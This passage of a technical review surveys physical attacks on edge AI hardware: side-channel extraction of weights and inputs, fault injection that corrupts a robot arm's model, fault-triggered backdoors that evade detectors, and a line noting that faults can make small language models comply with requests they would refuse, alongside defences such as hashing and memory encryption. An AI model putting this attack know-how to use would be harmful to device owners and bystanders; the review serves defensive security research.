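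*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023), which targeted Nvidia's Jetson boards, was the only attack on weights in the review aimed at a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU runs hundreds of calculations at once, and each adds noise to the measurement of the others. The researchers first had to reverse-engineer the machine code that Nvidia's software produces to learn the order in which the chip adds up the products of weights and inputs. They could then predict each running sum and recover the weights one by one.

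In *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), many of the same researchers later attacked the Tensor Cores, the part of a newer Nvidia GPU that specialises in multiplying matrices. A Tensor Core instruction multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once, so they added up the predicted leakage of all 16 multiplications, which matches the noisy measurements better than the prediction for just one.

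| Attack | Target | Weights and biases recovered | Traces needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano, 16-bit weights | 9,564 in two layers | Up to 20 million |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit weights | 316 in one layer | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million |
| Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano with Tensor Cores, 8-bit weights | 288 in one layer | 100,000 to 300,000 on average |

*Kraken*'s typical gain over the earlier attack, BarraCUDA, is probably threefold at most. *Kraken* contrasts its figures with the "millions of traces" that the earlier attack needed, but BarraCUDA's average on the same board was 300,000. In the best case, *Kraken* recovered one weight after about 10,000 traces by combining measurements from several moments when the chip used that weight.

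Recording the traces for BarraCUDA's attack on the Jetson Nano took ten days, aligning them took another day or two, and computing each weight then took about six minutes. At that speed, one machine would need 11 years to extract a million weights, although the job splits easily among many machines. The researchers judged that they lacked the resources for a full extraction but that a well-funded company or state would have them.

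That judgement now looks too pessimistic about the defence. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who measures the leakage without any noise. This attacker needs fewer than ten traces to recover a key for AES, the most widely used cipher, but may need more than 150,000 to recover even a simple network exactly.

Rounding explains part of the difference. A chip that uses 16-bit floating-point numbers can store 8 and about 8.008 but nothing in between. If the running sum has reached 8, many different guesses for the next weight lead to the same stored result, so an attacker cannot tell them apart by measurement. The rest of the difference comes from depth. A classifier discards detail as it processes an input, so its deeper layers receive less varied data, much of it zeros, which makes correlation analysis less effective there.

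A thief's copy can be just as accurate as the original even if its weights are slightly wrong. Qaiss and colleagues made good approximate copies of an eight-layer network with 5,000 perfect traces and of an 11-layer one with 20,000. For a 21-layer network, even 200,000 traces were not enough, and the computing cost over $5,000. The total number of weights has little effect on how many traces are needed, but the number seems to grow exponentially with the number of layers, and large language models commonly have dozens of layers.

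Noise makes the weights much harder to recover. Qaiss and colleagues tuned their simulation until it roughly reproduced BarraCUDA's results, which involved random weights instead of trained ones. When they also gave the simulated attacker the true values of all earlier weights, it recovered 86 percent of the first layer's weights exactly and 76 percent of the second's. They then switched to a trained model and made the attacker rely on its own earlier guesses. With the same 12 million traces, it recovered only 34 percent of the first layer's weights and under 2 percent of the second's.

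Qaiss and colleagues know of no one who has used side channels to extract every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device. The 2024 review had attributed this to errors that spread from one layer to the next. But Qaiss and colleagues found that rounding absorbs many small errors within a filter, so the shortage of varied data in deep layers is probably harder to overcome. They expect progress to require new methods, not just better instruments or more traces.

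Their simulations cover only floating-point arithmetic, but many edge devices use integers, and the Edge TPU accepts only 8-bit models. Qaiss and colleagues think integer models may be easier to attack, though BarraCUDA describes an obstacle. In the deeper layers of these models, the Jetson adds four products at a time, so an attacker has to guess four 8-bit weights together. That gives more than 4 billion combinations instead of 256, unless the attacker can make three of the four inputs zero.

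Nvidia acknowledged BarraCUDA's findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines to prevent physical access and information leakage. AMD responded similarly about its FPGAs.

### Reading what the device sees

Some attackers want the data rather than the model. *Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes an attack on the same Google chip that TPUXtract targeted. The researchers recorded the chip's emissions while it processed images, then used a generative neural network to reconstruct the images from the recordings. The method worked with several model architectures.

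Such reconstructions can mislead, because a generative network learns what typical images look like and may fill gaps with plausible detail that was never in the original. A reconstructed face could look convincing but match no real person. This matters less if the attacker only wants to know what kind of input it was. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions* (2025) describes an attack that predicts private attributes of the input directly from the emissions, without reconstructing the image. Horváth and colleagues had earlier recovered such attributes without any knowledge of the model.

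An attacker can also reconstruct audio from a device's power use, as Reibold, Meyers and Tahoori showed in *Talking Traces* with an FPGA running a neural network. Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, reports that such attacks on images and audio kept working under varying conditions and on different individual chips, so practising on a purchased unit helps here too. Meyers also showed that whoever trains a model can deliberately strengthen the link between its computation and its power use, so that someone measuring the power use can work out its output labels. A model from an untrusted supplier could contain such a leak.

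Stealing a device's input data requires different access from stealing its model's weights. Someone with a stolen camera can feed it known images for ten days to recover the weights, but its emissions during that time contain nothing about the people it filmed before the theft. The thief can get that footage only if it is still in storage. Capturing live data requires measuring the device while its owner is using it. Horváth and colleagues imagine a hospital employee who fits a probe to a portable ultrasound machine to steal its model, and the same probe could presumably also record emissions during examinations.

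Measuring from a distance would make this easier. *Kraken* includes an experiment with an antenna one metre from a desktop GPU, with glass between them, while the GPU ran a small language model. The researchers assumed they knew seven weights in a group of eight and tried to find the eighth. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates in three trials. They say that exploiting this is not yet practical and that metal shielding would stop it. The number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model generated was much easier to detect, because each one produced a separate burst in the signal.

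### When is copying worth the trouble?

Openly published weights aren't worth extracting, but many companies adapt an open model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief then has to extract only the additional weights. This would remove much of the work, but nobody has shown it in practice. The near-field attack on image networks relied on inputs that were mostly zero, and an attacker can't choose such inputs for a language model because it converts each token into a fixed list of numbers.

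A competitor who wants a working substitute may not need the weights. They can query the device, record its answers and train their own model on them. A cloud provider can limit the number of queries, but a device in the attacker's hands has no limit unless the maker built one in. Copying the model this way is cheaper than extracting the weights, which is a good argument against spending heavily on side-channel defences for a simple classifier. The argument is weaker for a proprietary model trained on data that a competitor can't easily collect.

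Recovering only part of a model also makes a substitute easier to train. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers that their simulated attack had recovered and retrained the rest. The more layers they had, the less training data they needed to match the original's accuracy. Adversarial examples computed on these partial copies also fooled the original more often than those from a model trained from scratch. An attacker who wants to deceive the other cameras in a fleet can therefore benefit from a side-channel attack that recovers only the first few layers.

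## How can physical interference change what a model does?

An attacker can use fault injection to make a model give wrong answers without copying it, logging in or changing a file. In *FATCAT*, Horvath and colleagues assume a device that starts only signed software, protects the model on its drive and has no open debug port. Without those protections, an attacker could replace the model file instead.

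### Four ways to disturb a chip

A chip computes in steps timed by a clock. During each step, signals travel through the logic, and at the next tick the registers store whatever has arrived. Designers choose the clock speed and supply voltage so that the signals always arrive in time. A short dip in the supply voltage slows the logic, so a register may store an old or half-finished value. The Berlin students got past Tesla's secure boot by disturbing the voltage. A clock tick that comes too early has a similar effect because it gives the logic less time.

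Electromagnetic injection sends a brief, strong current through a coil held close to the chip, which induces currents in the chip's wiring. These currents can flip stored bits or corrupt data moving between memory and processor, and the method works through a closed package. Light is the most precise of the four methods. A laser aimed at bare silicon releases electric charge that can switch individual transistors. However, the attacker has to open the package and needs specialised laboratory instruments, as Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*.

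All four methods typically make the chip skip an instruction or compute with a wrong number. A single error can be enough to change the model's answer. In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) used one clock glitch to make a neural network on an FPGA misclassify images. According to Hommes and colleagues, the glitch makes the chip skip the right answer. Malik, Aydin and Aysu call this misclassification targeted, although the term normally means that the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives. Hommes and colleagues also say that clock attacks of this kind assume an attacker who knows the hardware design and can alter its internal clock.

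### How long a fault lasts

A transient fault affects only one inference. If a pulse corrupts an intermediate result while a robot is processing a camera image, it spoils the plan based on that image, but the next image starts a fresh calculation.

A persistent fault changes something that later inferences reuse, most often the weights. The weights stay in DRAM after start-up, so any damage to them lasts until the model is reloaded. The file on the drive stays intact, so an investigator who later examines the storage will find nothing wrong. Restarting the device clears the fault and also erases the evidence of it.

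### The robot arm

Horvath and colleagues tested both kinds of fault on the robot arm mentioned earlier. Its Jetson Orin Nano ran a small open model called SmolVLA, and the arm had to pick up a red cube and place it in a box. SmolVLA plans 50 steps at a time, but the arm requests a new plan every 19 steps, about every 0.6 seconds, so a plan spoiled by a transient fault does not control the arm for long.

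Most single pulses during inference had no effect. Depending on the stage of the computation, 16 to 32 percent produced a plan containing an invalid number, which the software could detect. Up to 7 percent produced what the researchers call a silent fault, in which at least one joint was 10 degrees or more off course but the motion looked ordinary. Violent motions were rare, and at most 0.4 percent of attempts in any series changed the plan by 100 degrees or more. In those cases, several of the arm's joints swung across most of their range in under a second. The following plans brought the arm back within about two seconds, without damage.

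Pulses during start-up were more dangerous. The researchers sent pulses during 163 loads of the model and corrupted 27 of them (17 percent). After 16 of the corrupted loads, the model produced invalid numbers. After nine others, it produced erratic plans that were wrong by 106 to 192 degrees, and it kept doing so until someone reloaded it. The remaining two changed the plan by less than 6 degrees.

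About one in 18 pulsed loads left the arm with a dangerous model, and an attacker can restart the device after a failed attempt. This rate is only a rough guide because it combines eleven series of tests with different settings.

Horvath and colleagues also found that faults can make small language models comply with harmful requests that they would normally refuse.

### Why checking for invalid numbers is not enough

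The arm's standard software stops the robot when a plan contains an invalid number, or NaN ("not a number"). (The researchers changed it to skip the bad plan and continue with the previous one.) Stopping is sensible, but the check misses the many faults that produce no invalid number.

The Jetson encrypts its memory in blocks of 16 bytes, so a disturbed block decrypts to random bytes. SmolVLA's weights are 16-bit floating-point numbers, so each block holds eight of them. Such a number has one sign bit, five exponent bits that set its size, and ten bits for its digits. It is invalid or infinite only if all five exponent bits are ones. For random bits, the chance of that is 1 in 2⁵, or 1 in 32. The chance that eight random numbers include at least one invalid or infinite value is

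1 − (31/32)⁸ ≈ 0.22

A check of the stored weights would therefore miss 78 percent of faults that garble a single block. Its chances improve as the damage grows:

| Garbled blocks | Random weights | Chance of an invalid or infinite value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 22% |
| 2 | 16 | 40% |
| 3 | 24 | 53% |
| 6 | 48 | 78% |

The number format also affects how often a garbled block contains an invalid or infinite value. The bfloat16 format, which is common in AI, has eight exponent bits, so this happens only about 3 percent of the time.

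Checking the model's output works better than checking its weights for invalid values, because very large weights can cause an overflow later in the calculation. In simulations by Horvath and colleagues, one garbled block in the stored weights led to an invalid output 47 percent of the time. An output check caught 59 percent of the real loads, which had between one and six garbled blocks each. The nine loads that made the arm dangerous contained no invalid weights, but some of their weights were far too large. In one load, weights smaller than 0.05 had turned into values such as −7,756 and 3,672.

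Physical interference can change what a model does by flipping even a single bit in its weights. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight of 0.05 multiplies it by 65,536, which gives about 3,277. An 8-bit integer weight has no exponent, so a single flip changes it by at most half of its range.

Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, tested whether integer weights are safer in practice. They stored parts of four image classifiers in a memory chip, disturbed it with one pulse, and ran the damaged models on a desktop computer. Most of the floating-point models dropped to the level of random guessing. One large network with 8-bit weights kept its normal accuracy of 68 percent when the pulse hit a part of it that tolerated damage, but fell to 0.15 percent when it hit a more sensitive part. Integer weights reduce the harm from small faults, then, but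 they cannot replace a check. (These were large faults: at the most sensitive spot, a pulse corrupted about 15 percent of the chip's bytes.)

### An accelerator that stays wrong

The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, whose USB traffic revealed a complete model in Treff's thesis, is also vulnerable to electromagnetic pulses. In *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2025), Bhasin, Jap and colleagues removed the stick's plastic case and disturbed it with pulses while it ran a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. In one example, the network classified a digit as a 5 with 98 percent confidence before the fault and as a 2 with 100 percent confidence afterward.

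With settings already known to work, 21 percent of injections caused a misclassification, 32 percent caused a system error and 47 percent had no useful effect. Finding those settings took 10 million injections, and most of the visible effects were crashes. The 21 percent success rate therefore applies to an attacker who has already found working settings, which someone could realistically do by practising on a purchased unit.

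That test used bursts of pulses and examined single wrong answers. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, tested larger networks with one pulse per trial and examined what happened after the pulse. In 18 to 31 percent of trials at a sensitive spot, accuracy fell from over 70 percent to below 5 percent and stayed there until they reloaded the model. The software reported no error and answered each request as normal. In 12 of the 22 collapses they recorded in full, the stick gave every image the same label.

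The collapse also occurred when the pulse hit a stick that had a model loaded but was not running it. A maker who verifies the weights only during loading would miss damage done afterwards. Kučerák and colleagues also could not rule out that the pulse had damaged the stick's instructions or settings rather than the weights, and checking only the weights would not reveal that.

### Backdoors that only a fault can trigger

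An attacker can barely control the errors caused by the faults described so far. Hommes and colleagues gained that control by first giving the model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a trigger later activates. The trigger is usually a pattern in the input, such as a sticker on a road sign. In their attack, it is an unusual value that a fault produces in a single byte of the computation.

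The attacker first studies an identical chip to learn which value a fault produces. They then plant the backdoor by altering the training data or editing the finished weights, so that this value leads to an answer they chose. This requires access to the model before it ships and to the device afterwards. Without the fault, the backdoored model is as accurate as a clean one. The same fault has no effect on a clean model, because one wrong byte normally doesn't change the answer.

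In tests on a common microcontroller running small image classifiers, between 6 and 34 percent of electromagnetic pulses produced the value the attacker intended. Voltage glitches produced it almost every time in some of the models' layers. In every test where the value appeared, the model gave the answer the attacker had chosen.

Inspecting a model before use may not reveal a backdoor that is triggered by a fault inside the network. The researchers ran four established backdoor detectors on a classifier of everyday objects. Three found a backdoor with a trigger in the input image, but none found one with a trigger in the network's second layer. Most detectors search for suspicious inputs, and the second backdoor works with a clean input. When the researchers adapted one detector to inject the fault during its search, it found the backdoor but also rejected nearly all normal images.

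Someone who can tamper with a model before shipment could plant an ordinary backdoor with much less effort than a fault-triggered one. The extra work is worthwhile mainly if the buyer inspects models carefully, as a military customer might.

### How far these results carry

All of these experiments used development boards or plug-in accelerators rather than finished products. Horvath and colleagues treated their board as a stand-in for a locked device and logged in to it only to run and measure the tests. Hommes and colleagues added a signal to the software to mark the start of the targeted operation. They expect the attack to be harder without that signal but still possible.

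The models were also small, and the hardware was partly open. Horvath and colleagues describe an attacker who holds a compact injector next to a robot's computer during a maintenance break, but in their experiment they first had to remove the heatsink and cool the chip with a fan. That would be difficult to do unnoticed in a factory, but easy for the robot's owner or a thief with a workbench. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. Equipment costing under $1,000 also caused faults on the board, though the researchers did not report a full robot attack with it.

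Success rates vary greatly with the settings. When Kučerák and colleagues pulsed an idle stick at 2,750 random points, only three pulses caused a clear collapse, whereas 18 to 29 percent of pulses did at the sensitive spot. They had only one stick, so nobody knows whether another would respond the same way. The experiments show that these faults are possible and repeatable on the tested hardware, but not how likely an attacker would be to succeed against an unfamiliar product.

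### Defences and their costs

Crashes are the easiest faults to handle. A watchdog timer, which restarts a device that has stopped responding, costs almost nothing. Kučerák and colleagues found that restarting the stick and reloading its model always fixed a crash. Faults that leave the device running are harder, and the right defence depends on how long they last.

| Defence | Transient fault | Persistent fault | Main cost |
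| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hashing the weights | Misses it | Detects it at the next check | Time to read the whole model |
| Error-correcting memory | Repairs a few wrong bits in memory | Repairs a few wrong bits in memory | Extra memory |
| Repeating the computation on the same chip | Detects it unless both runs fail alike | Misses it if both runs use the damaged weights | At least double the computing time |
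| A second accelerator with its own copy | Detects it | Detects it | More hardware and power |
| Independent motion limits | Stop violent motions | Stop violent motions | Some fast but legitimate motions |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or a region of memory that changes if any bit changes. The device calculates the hash of the weights in memory and compares it with a trusted value in secure storage. Horvath and colleagues recommend repeating this check while the device runs. They note that Ollama and vLLM, two popular programs for running language models, do not check weights once they are in memory.

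Hashing the model to check for damage takes time. Suppose a processor can hash 500 MB per second and has to check a 1 GB model (both figures are invented). One check takes 2 seconds, during which the robot arm would have requested three new plans. Checking once a minute would use about 3 percent of the processor's time, but a damaged model could then control the arm for up to a minute. The device can also check only the most important layers, or wait until it is idle.

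Simpler checks are faster but less thorough. Breier and colleagues cite RADAR, which stores a two-bit checksum for each group of weights. It detects 96.1 percent of attacks and adds about 1 percent to the computing time. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) instead runs a fixed test input through a language model and compares the result with a stored reference. This detected more than 94 percent of single flipped bits and added 1 to 7.7 percent to the running time. It can also reveal damage outside the weights, but it may miss a transient fault that spoils a user's answer and disappears before the test runs. The experiments flipped bits in software on a server, so the figures don't show how well the method would detect a real pulse on an edge device.

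The Intel stick doesn't let its host computer read the weights back, so the host can't hash them. Kučerák and colleagues suggest periodically having the stick classify a known image, but this misses faults that don't change its answer for that image. Language models also keep intermediate results from earlier text in memory and reuse them. A hash of the weights doesn't cover these results, and *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing them separately each time the model reuses them.

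**Error-correcting memory** stores extra check bits with the data. The usual version repairs one wrong bit in each group and detects two. It was designed for accidental errors, and Horvath and colleagues warn that a concentrated pulse often flips more bits than the memory can handle. Many edge accelerators lack this kind of memory. In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) put the check bits of a conventional design at 1.22 MB for ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. That is about 11 percent extra if each weight takes one byte.

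Rahaman and colleagues' own design needs no extra memory because it protects only the most sensitive layers and hides the check bits in the least important bits of other weights. It also uses a secret key to spread neighbouring weights over different groups, so that concentrated damage is less likely to overwhelm any one group. In simulations, models stayed within about one percentage point of their normal accuracy with up to 12 percent of bits wrong. However, they assumed that errors occur only in the protected layers and not in the weights that carry the check bits, and an attacker's pulse may well hit both.

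**Duplicated computation** detects faults by performing an operation twice and comparing the results. Hommes and colleagues mixed different random numbers into the two runs, so that the same fault is unlikely to affect both in the same way. When they protected the copying of input data this way and fired 500 pulses at it, the check raised an alarm for 21.4 percent of the pulses, and no fault went undetected. But protecting the network's main multiplication step turned one instruction into ten, which would make the whole model roughly ten times slower. Two well-placed faults could still defeat the check. Their equipment could not fire again quickly enough to do this, though other equipment can.

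If the weights are damaged, running the model twice will give the same wrong answer both times. To detect this, the device needs a second accelerator with its own copy of the model, or a third if it must resolve mismatches by majority vote. The added cost is easier to justify in a car than in a doorbell.

**Independent motion limits.** A robot can also run a simple program that rejects any plan from the model that exceeds a joint's range or moves a joint too far in one step. Horvath and colleagues did not test this defence, but when they let the arm run with persistently damaged models, 83 percent of the plans exceeded the joint limits, and every plan contained a jump of more than 10 degrees between steps. A 10-degree limit on jumps would have stopped them all, using almost no computing time.

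A separate controller should enforce the limits, because a fault could disable a check that runs on the same chip as the model. The limits don't catch silent faults, which by definition stay within both of them. In the early tests, silent faults typically moved a joint 21 to 26 degrees off course, enough to miss the box or touch a hand. A camera has no equivalent of a joint limit, because a wrong label looks as plausible as a right one.

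## What protections are built into the processor and its memory?

A device has to protect its model while the device starts up, while the weights sit in memory, and while the chip computes with them. A gap at any one stage can be enough for an attacker. Nvidia's Jetson boards, the target of several attacks described above, are a convenient example because Nvidia publishes how their protections work. Some of these protections are off until the company that builds the board into a product turns them on.

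### Checking the first software

An attacker could replace any program that checks other software, so the checking has to begin with code that nobody can change. This code, together with the hardware it relies on, is called the root of trust. On a Jetson, the code is the boot ROM, a small program built into the chip.

According to Nvidia's *Boot ROM Core Concept*, the boot ROM loads the first stage of firmware from storage after power-on, then authenticates, decrypts and runs it. The device maker signs the firmware with a private key, which should never leave its premises, and ships the matching public key with the firmware. The chip holds only a hash of the public key, in fuses that the maker can burn from 0 to 1 but never back. The boot ROM checks the public key against this hash and uses the key to verify the signature. Reading the hash doesn't let an attacker sign firmware, because signing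 requires the private key.

Each stage then checks the next, and the whole chain is called secure boot. It stops an attacker from installing altered firmware, such as a version that sends out the model's decryption key. It doesn't stop anyone from reading the storage, and it accepts genuine firmware that has a security flaw. A fault can also make the processor skip the check, which is how the Berlin students got into Tesla's computer.

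Nvidia's *Secure Boot* explains that the fuse-based checks end at the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. Later checks use a separate set of keys. A maker who burns the fuses but doesn't set up those keys leaves the operating system unchecked. The maker still has to sign or encrypt the model file separately. The newer Jetson Thor accepts firmware signed with any of 16 keys, 15 of which the maker can revoke. If someone steals a signing key, the maker can switch to another without replacing every device.

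None of this works until the device maker burns the fuses. In *How to set DBGEN and NIDEN signals on factory-fresh Orin AGX?*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reported that every fuse on a newly bought Orin board was at zero. That is only one board, but it fits Nvidia's instructions, which leave it to the device maker to generate the keys and burn the fuses.

### Old versions and debug ports

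A signature proves that the maker released a piece of software, but not that the software is current. An attacker could therefore install an older version that has a valid signature and a security flaw the maker has since fixed. Rollback prevention blocks this by comparing the software's version number with one stored in the hardware's fuses. According to Nvidia's *Rollback Protection*, a Jetson Orin stops booting if the software's number is lower. If it is higher, the device burns more fuses so that the stored number matches.

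Orin has 128 fuse bits for rollback protection, so a maker who raised the version number every month would run out after 10 years and 8 months. These fuses directly protect only one configuration file, which lists the minimum versions of most other components. By default, the device doesn't burn them, so an attacker could presumably restore an old configuration file along with the old software it lists, and all the version numbers would match. To prevent this, the maker has to burn a separate opt-in fuse.

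The debug port, which usually follows the JTAG standard, also needs to be locked. Nvidia's *Enabling JTAG Support on Secure Targets*, which covers its automotive systems, explains that start-up code closes the port once the maker has burned the production fuse. Reopening it requires a special configuration file, which the boot ROM on a production device accepts only with a valid signature. Engineers can include one chip's unique number in the file, which should prevent a file made for one repair from opening the ports of the whole fleet. Closing the port removes the easiest way to read weights from a running chip, but an attacker can still try the storage, the wires to the memory, and side channels.

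### Keeping the keys

The key to an encrypted drive needs to be stored somewhere safer than the drive itself. An Nvidia Jetson can hold secret keys in its fuses and use them to unlock other keys chosen by the device's maker. According to Nvidia's *Disk Encryption*, a protected program then supplies the drive's passphrase once during each start-up. The device's maker has to enable this when installing the software and replace a sample key that Nvidia supplies to all its customers.

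Fuses keep their values without power, so a laboratory can open the chip and try to read them under a microscope. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the key. It measures tiny accidental differences between circuits designed to be identical. For example, each cell of a small memory tends to settle at either 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. The device derives a key from this pattern at every start-up, using an error-correcting code to correct the few cells that change. The maker cannot choose this key, so it normally uses the PUF's key to encrypt the keys it did choose.

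With either method, the key is exposed while the chip uses it. Lee and colleagues cite researchers who exploited a processor's separate power supplies to preserve data in its on-chip memory, much as a cold-boot attack preserves data in DRAM. Others recovered a secret from the imprint it had left on the memory cells holding it. The circuit that decrypts the data also leaks information, and simulations by Qaiss and colleagues suggest that recovering its key takes far fewer traces than recovering a network's weights. Encrypting the weights without protecting the decryption circuit may therefore give an attacker an easier target.

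### Starbleed

The Starbleed attack of 2020 showed how a design can fail even if its ciphers are sound. AMD's 7-series FPGAs load an encrypted bitstream that defines their circuitry and includes a code to prove it is authentic. The chip acted on commands in the bitstream as it decrypted them and checked the code only at the end. The researchers altered an encrypted bitstream so that the chip copied a piece of decrypted data into a register that kept its contents after the check failed. They then read the register, and repeated the process until they had the whole design, without ever learning the key.

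AMD's 7-series chips decrypt data before authenticating it. This flaw is part of the silicon, so AMD can't remove it with an update. Oesch and colleagues caution that other chip families do not necessarily share it. The Jetson's boot ROM avoids the mistake by authenticating firmware before decrypting and running it.

### Encrypting the memory

After starting, the device copies the weights into DRAM, where an attacker could read them by cooling the memory or tapping its wires. Jetson Orin and Thor boards encrypt all of this memory by default. According to Nvidia's *Memory Encryption*, Orin gained the feature in a January 2023 software release, and the added delay is too small to affect performance.

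The boards use AES-XTS, which applies the AES cipher to blocks of 16 bytes:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the original data, C is the encrypted data, and E is AES with a secret key. The symbol ⊕ means XOR (exclusive or), which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. T, known as the tweak, is a number the chip derives from the memory address using a second key.

In a simplified example with 4-bit blocks and an invented cipher, the chip writes 0101 to address A, then to address B, then to A again.

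| Write | T | P ⊕ T | E(P ⊕ T) | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Address A | 0011 | 0110 | 1100 | 1111 |
| Address B | 1000 | 1101 | 0001 | 1001 |
| Address A again | 0011 | 0110 | 1100 | 1111 |

The tweak hides that A and B hold the same value. But nothing in the formula changes with time, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker could see these repeats with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory to read or alter the traffic. If a camera kept writing its latest result to the same block, and nothing else in the block changed, the attacker could learn to tell "person" from "nobody" without decrypting anything.

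Researchers have exploited such repeats in servers. Exploiting them would be harder on a Jetson than in a server with removable memory modules, because the Jetson's memory chips are soldered to the board.

### Altered data and old data

Memory also needs integrity, so that the processor can detect altered data, and freshness, so that it is guaranteed to read the latest version and not an old copy. AES-XTS provides neither, which is why the Jetson that Horvath and colleagues tested kept using its garbled weights instead of rejecting them. An attacker who can write to the memory could also record an encrypted block and later put it back at the same address, where it would decrypt correctly. A robot might then act on a camera image from a minute ago and miss a person who has since moved next to it.

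Stronger designs give each block a version number, or counter, that increases with every write. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, describe the usual form of encryption:

C = P ⊕ E(address, version)

The cipher produces a pad, a string of random-looking bits to be used only once. The version number changes with each write, so the same data encrypts differently every time it is written. The chip can compute the pad while it waits for the memory, which hides most of the delay. But a version number must never repeat at the same address. If two writes used the same pad, an attacker could XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel the pad and learn how the two pieces of data differ.

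On its own, this method protects against tampering less well than AES-XTS. An attacker who flips one encrypted bit flips only that bit of the data, so they could make one small weight enormous without changing its neighbours. Designers therefore add a tag, a short code that the chip computes from the data, the address, the version number and a secret key. Without the key, an attacker can't produce a valid tag for altered data.

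Even a tag doesn't guarantee that a block is current. The counters are too numerous to fit on the chip, so they are usually stored in DRAM as well, and an attacker can restore an old block together with its old counter and old tag, which will all match. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard remedy, a tree of tags. Each tag covers a group of counters, a higher tag covers a group of those tags, and so on up to a single root inside the chip, so a restored old counter no longer matches the root.

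All this takes up memory. Xuan and colleagues assume an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data. Intel's SGX, a protected mode for PC and server processors, uses a 7-byte counter for the same amount. Together they add

8/64 + 7/64 = 15/64 ≈ 23%

On a board with 8 GB of memory, tags and counters would occupy about 1.5 GB, and the tree would need a little more. In the version that Hua and colleagues used for comparison, eight counters and their tag share a 64-byte line, which brings the total overhead to about 27 percent.

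| Scheme | Secrecy | Detects altered data | Detects old data | Extra memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AES-XTS | Yes, but repeats show | No | No | None |
| Counters | Yes | No | No | 11% |
| Counters and tags | Yes | Yes | No | 23% |
| Counters, tags and a tree | Yes | Yes | Yes | 27% |

Fetching the extra data also takes time. In simulations of an FPGA accelerator, Hua and colleagues found that general-purpose protection of this kind reduced performance by 20 to 30 percent, and by more when the memory was slower. Edge boards tend to have slower memory than servers, which may be one reason why Nvidia's boards lack it.

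### Why weights are cheaper to authenticate

A device normally writes its weights to memory once, when it loads the model, and afterwards only reads them, so one version number is enough for all the weights. That number fits in a register on the chip, where an attacker at the memory bus can't change it. The weights therefore need neither counters stored in memory nor an integrity tree.

Working data, such as the results that one layer passes to the next, changes with every input. Hua and colleagues avoided storing counters for this data too. An accelerator works through a model's layers in a known order, so it can build each version number from the count of inputs so far and the current layer's number. With 8 bits for the layer and 56 bits for the inputs, a camera processing 30 images per second could run for about 76 million years before a number repeated. The chip must still compute new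 tags whenever it writes results, whereas the weights keep the tags from when they were loaded.

Larger blocks require fewer tags. A 1 GB model needs 125 MB of tags at 8 bytes per 64-byte line, but only about 2 MB if each tag covers 4 kB. Hua and colleagues reduced the slowdown to less than 1 percent by using larger blocks and generating version numbers on the chip.

Xuan and colleagues take this further and use a single tag for all of a model's weights. However, the chip must read the whole model before it can check the tag, so it may act on altered weights before it detects the change. Large blocks are also wasteful when the accelerator needs only part of one, because it must fetch the rest to check the tag. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which the best choice of blocks improved performance by up to 33 percent.

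Combining all the tags in a layer with XOR saves space but can weaken the protection, because XOR gives the same result whatever the order of the tags. Xuan and colleagues point out that an attacker could then shuffle the blocks within a layer undetected, unless each tag also includes its block's position.

Xuan and colleagues' own design has a shortcut that looks risky. It computes one pad for each 64-byte line and varies it for the four 16-byte parts by adding values derived from the key. In the basic version, these values seem to be the same for every line. An attacker who knew the contents of one line, perhaps because it was all zeros, could calculate the differences between the values and use them on other lines. The paper also describes a variant for faster memory that derives new values for each address and version, which should avoid the problem.

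Encryption doesn't hide memory addresses, which can reveal a model's structure. Hua and colleagues treat the structure as public. A technique called oblivious RAM hides the pattern of memory accesses completely, but it slows them considerably. Lee and colleagues describe methods with less overhead, which mix up the accesses at the boundaries between layers or add dummy requests. These methods mislead an attacker about the structure, but without a mathematical guarantee.

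### Moving the memory inside the package

A designer can also put the memory wires out of reach. AMD offers this on its Versal Premium Gen 2, a family of chips that combine processors with FPGA circuitry. AMD presented the chips in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design. Its talk included a threat model for physical AI, meaning AI in machines such as robots that act on their surroundings. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Versal Premium Gen2 at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the attacks AMD plans for include:

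- listening on the connections between chips
- tapping the circuit-board traces to the memory or to PCIe devices (PCIe is the usual link to accelerators and drives)
- replacing a device with another
- swapping a network, storage or accelerator card.

This is a clear change from AMD's advice on its 7-series chips. But the new list covers only attacks that take place outside the chip's package, so it omits the optical attacks that prompted the earlier advice.

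The Versal chips encrypt PCIe traffic with the Integrity and Data Encryption standard and network traffic with the MACsec standard. Link encryption would have hidden the model that Treff recorded as it was being sent to the Intel stick. For memory, AMD described both AES-XTS and AES-GCM with rolling counters, which it said block replay attacks. AES-GCM is a standard form of counter encryption with an authentication tag.

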